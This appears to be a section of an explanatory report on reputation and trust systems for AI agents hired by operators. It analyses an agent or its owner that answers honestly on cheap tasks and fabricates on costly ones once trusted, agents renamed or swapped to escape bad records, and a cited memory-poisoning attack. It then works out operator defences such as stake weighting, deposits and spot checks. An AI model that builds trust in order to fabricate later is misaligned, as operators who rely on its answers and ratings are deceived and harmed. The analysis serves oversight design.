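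A single overall score can also hide large differences between fields. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. An operator with enough data should keep a separate record for each field. *Trust via Reputation of Conviction* (Iyengar, 2026) likewise defines reputation over a particular domain of claims. A source gains standing when independent checkers who have seen its evidence come to agree with it. This would give credit to an agent that correctly contradicts an outdated reference answer.

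### Spending trust earned on cheap tasks

An agent's record on low-stakes tasks can mislead an operator who uses it to assign a high-stakes one. Suppose an operator gives high-stakes work to any agent with a Beta reputation of at least 0.95 and counts honest admissions of ignorance as good outcomes. An agent takes 50 tasks on which a mistake would cost the operator $10. It answers 30 correctly and admits that it doesn't know the other 20, which gives it a rating of 0.98. The operator then assigns it a task on which a mistake would cost $5,000, and the agent makes up an answer because it doesn't know the real one.

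If the operator discovers the fabrication, the rating falls only to 0.96, so the agent still qualifies for costly work. A second discovery lowers it to 0.94, and the agent loses access. If the operator catches 60% of such fabrications, the agent will submit about three on average before that happens. Giving recent tasks more weight barely helps. With a recency factor of 0.99, the rating after the first discovery is 0.953, and 20 more clean cheap tasks raise it to 0.966.

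Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) explains why a dishonest adviser might behave this way. The listener doesn't know whether the adviser is a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Over a series of decisions that vary in importance, an enemy can gain by telling the truth when little is at stake, so that the listener still believes the enemy when a lie becomes worthwhile. The enemy loses its credibility once the listener catches the lie.

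The same trade-off applies to an agent's owner, the person or company that runs the agent and earns money from it. Suppose the costly task pays $1,000 unless the operator finds that the answer was invented, and discovery also costs the owner $300 in future profit. Fabricating is then profitable, because on average it gains 0.4 × $1,000 = $400 and loses 0.6 × $300 = $180. On a task that pays $2, it gains 80 cents and still loses $180. The owner does best with an agent that admits ignorance when a task pays less than $450 and fabricates when it pays more.

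An honest agent and this opportunistic one behave identically on low-stakes tasks, so if the operator starts out 80% sure that an agent is honest, 5,000 such tasks without a lie should leave the operator 80% sure. Tasks on which an opportunist would sometimes lie are more informative. If it would lie half the time on medium-stakes tasks, one honest admission of ignorance on such a task raises the figure to 89%, and three raise it to 97%.

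A language model can produce the same pattern without planning it. An agent may be careful on small tasks because they resemble its training, and invent answers on large ones because they are harder. Whether or not the pattern is planned, an agent's record on small tasks is a poor guide to how it will handle large ones.

Weighting outcomes by the money at stake makes the record more informative. If $1,000 of successful work counts as one good outcome, the 50 cheap tasks add up to half an outcome and a rating of 0.6. The agent would need $18,000 of work without a failure to reach 0.95, whereas the unweighted rule requires 18 tasks, worth $180. A fabricated answer on a $5,000 task would count as five bad outcomes and lower a newly qualified agent's rating to 0.76.

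Weighting can hurt honest agents, because one mistake on a large task can outweigh months of good work. The rating also depends on the choice of unit. If $10 counts as one outcome, the agent still reaches 0.98 on small tasks, and its rating drops sharply only after it has done the damage. The operator can avoid depending on the unit by limiting each agent to task sizes it has already handled successfully, but this leaves few agents for the largest jobs.

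Other remedies change the owner's calculation directly. In the example, the owner could post a deposit that it loses if the operator finds a fabrication. A deposit of $367 would be enough, because a 60% chance of losing both the deposit and the $300 in future profit makes the average loss equal to the $400 gain. Checking costly work often enough to raise the detection rate from 60% to above 77% would also be enough. A penalty that grows with reputation gives a trusted agent more to lose.

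Checking the work is the safest choice for a single high-stakes task, because no rating earned on smaller tasks shows how the agent will behave on it. The operator can also plant a few tasks that have known answers and look equally high-stakes.

### Renamed, copied and updated agents

Every remedy that relies on a record assumes that the agent that earned the record will do the next task. Hu and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for language-model agents, because an agent's model, instructions, tools or stored memory can change while its name stays the same. They compare such a record to the credit score of a person with dissociative identity disorder, whose different personalities may act under the one name that holds the score.

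They describe three ways to escape a record or exploit one. An owner can swap the model behind a well-rated name, or easily abandon a badly rated name and start again under a new one. Someone else can copy a trusted agent's behaviour, modify the copy and benefit from its resemblance to the original. Existing identity schemes don't prevent these tactics. ERC-8004, for example, ties an agent's record to a cryptocurrency wallet address, so the owner can replace the software and keep the record.

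An agent's behaviour can also change without any action by the owner. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories in agents with a 98.2% success rate, using only ordinary queries. They also argue that a rating can't discipline an agent the way it disciplines a person. The model's weights don't change while it works, so a bad rating affects its behaviour only if someone puts the rating in its prompt or retrains the model. They conclude that operators should rely on limits and monitoring during the work instead of reputation afterwards.

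This is a strong argument against trusting the ratings of unknown agents on an open market, but parts of it go too far. A rating can help an operator choose an agent even if the agent never learns of it, as when OpenRouter reordered hosts. Owners and developers also respond to lost sales. Yang and colleagues' simulated sellers became more honest after a reminder about their ratings, though the reminder also told them what to do.

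Copying an agent can make its record either more or less useful. If 1,000 copies run the same model with the same instructions and tools, a failure by one is evidence about all of them, so the operator can pool their records and learn much faster than from a single worker. But the copies will tend to fail on the same tasks, so replacing one with another doesn't protect against those failures.

### Version-bound records

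The operator can attach the record to a particular version of the agent, so that an owner can't swap the software and keep the good reputation. Hu and colleagues recommend using cryptography to tie the agent's identity to its model, prompt, tools and memory, with any change triggering a new evaluation and resetting its reputation. Their proposal therefore still uses reputation, but attaches it to the configuration instead of the name.

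They acknowledge that it is hard to decide which changes to an agent should erase its record. Memory may change after every task, and a model like Cursor's may change several times a day. If every change erased the record, most agents would always be newcomers. But if changes to memory never did, an agent whose memory had been poisoned would keep its good rating.

A compromise is to carry over part of the old record. Suppose an agent has 950 good outcomes and 50 bad ones when its owner replaces the model, and the new version fails 10 of its first 20 tasks. If the operator keeps the whole record, the rating is still 0.94. A full reset gives 0.5, which is accurate here but rests on only 20 tasks. Carrying over a tenth of the old record gives 0.87. The operator can choose the fraction by running both versions on the same private test questions and keeping more of the record when the results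 are similar.

### Entry costs

Tying records to versions doesn't stop an owner from abandoning a poorly rated identity and registering a new one. Under Beta reputation, a new agent starts at 0.5, so any agent rated below that can improve its rating by starting again. Hu and colleagues cite a proof by Friedman and Resnick that when new identities are free, no arrangement does better than treating newcomers worse until they have proved themselves.

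In the fabrication example, an owner using a throwaway name has no future profit to lose and gains $400 on average. A non-refundable entry fee above $400 removes the profit if the name can be used for only one costly task, but honest newcomers pay it too. A refundable deposit, lost only when the operator finds a fabrication, would have to be at least $667, because an owner who fabricates forfeits it only 60% of the time. An honest owner gets it back unless the operator mistakes an error for a fabrication.

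Probation can serve the same purpose. An agent that must complete $18,000 of clean work before it gets a $5,000 task loses a lot by abandoning its name. Hu and colleagues accept that mass renaming could become uneconomical if identities were expensive enough, but they point out that this relies more on economic regulation than on reputation. The owner can also still change the software behind the name.

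### Rating the owner

The operator can instead rate the company that owns the agent. A company usually keeps its name longer than any one version of its software, can pay damages and has future sales to lose. If it runs 20 agents, each would bring in $300 of future profit from this operator. If one proven fabrication loses the business of all 20, the company risks $6,000, far more than the $667 needed to make fabrication unprofitable in the example. Like any larger penalty, this also gives the company more reason to make its agents' failures hard to find.

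Hu and colleagues agree that holding owners responsible works when an identifiable company is behind the agent, but they expect such cases to become less common. When agents hire other agents, the company at the end of the chain may have little control over what happens, and some agents may have no owner. They discuss a proposal by Arbel and colleagues for "algorithmic corporations", legal entities that people own and AI systems run. These entities could hold property and pay for the harm they cause.

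An operator who buys from known suppliers can avoid much of this by refusing agents without an identifiable owner and holding each supplier responsible for any agents it hires. The owner's rating shouldn't replace the agent's, because a company with a good record may still release a bad version. A company can also close and reopen under another name. That takes more effort than renaming an agent but may be worthwhile if the gain is large enough, so the operator needs a deposit or insurance that remains available after the company closes.
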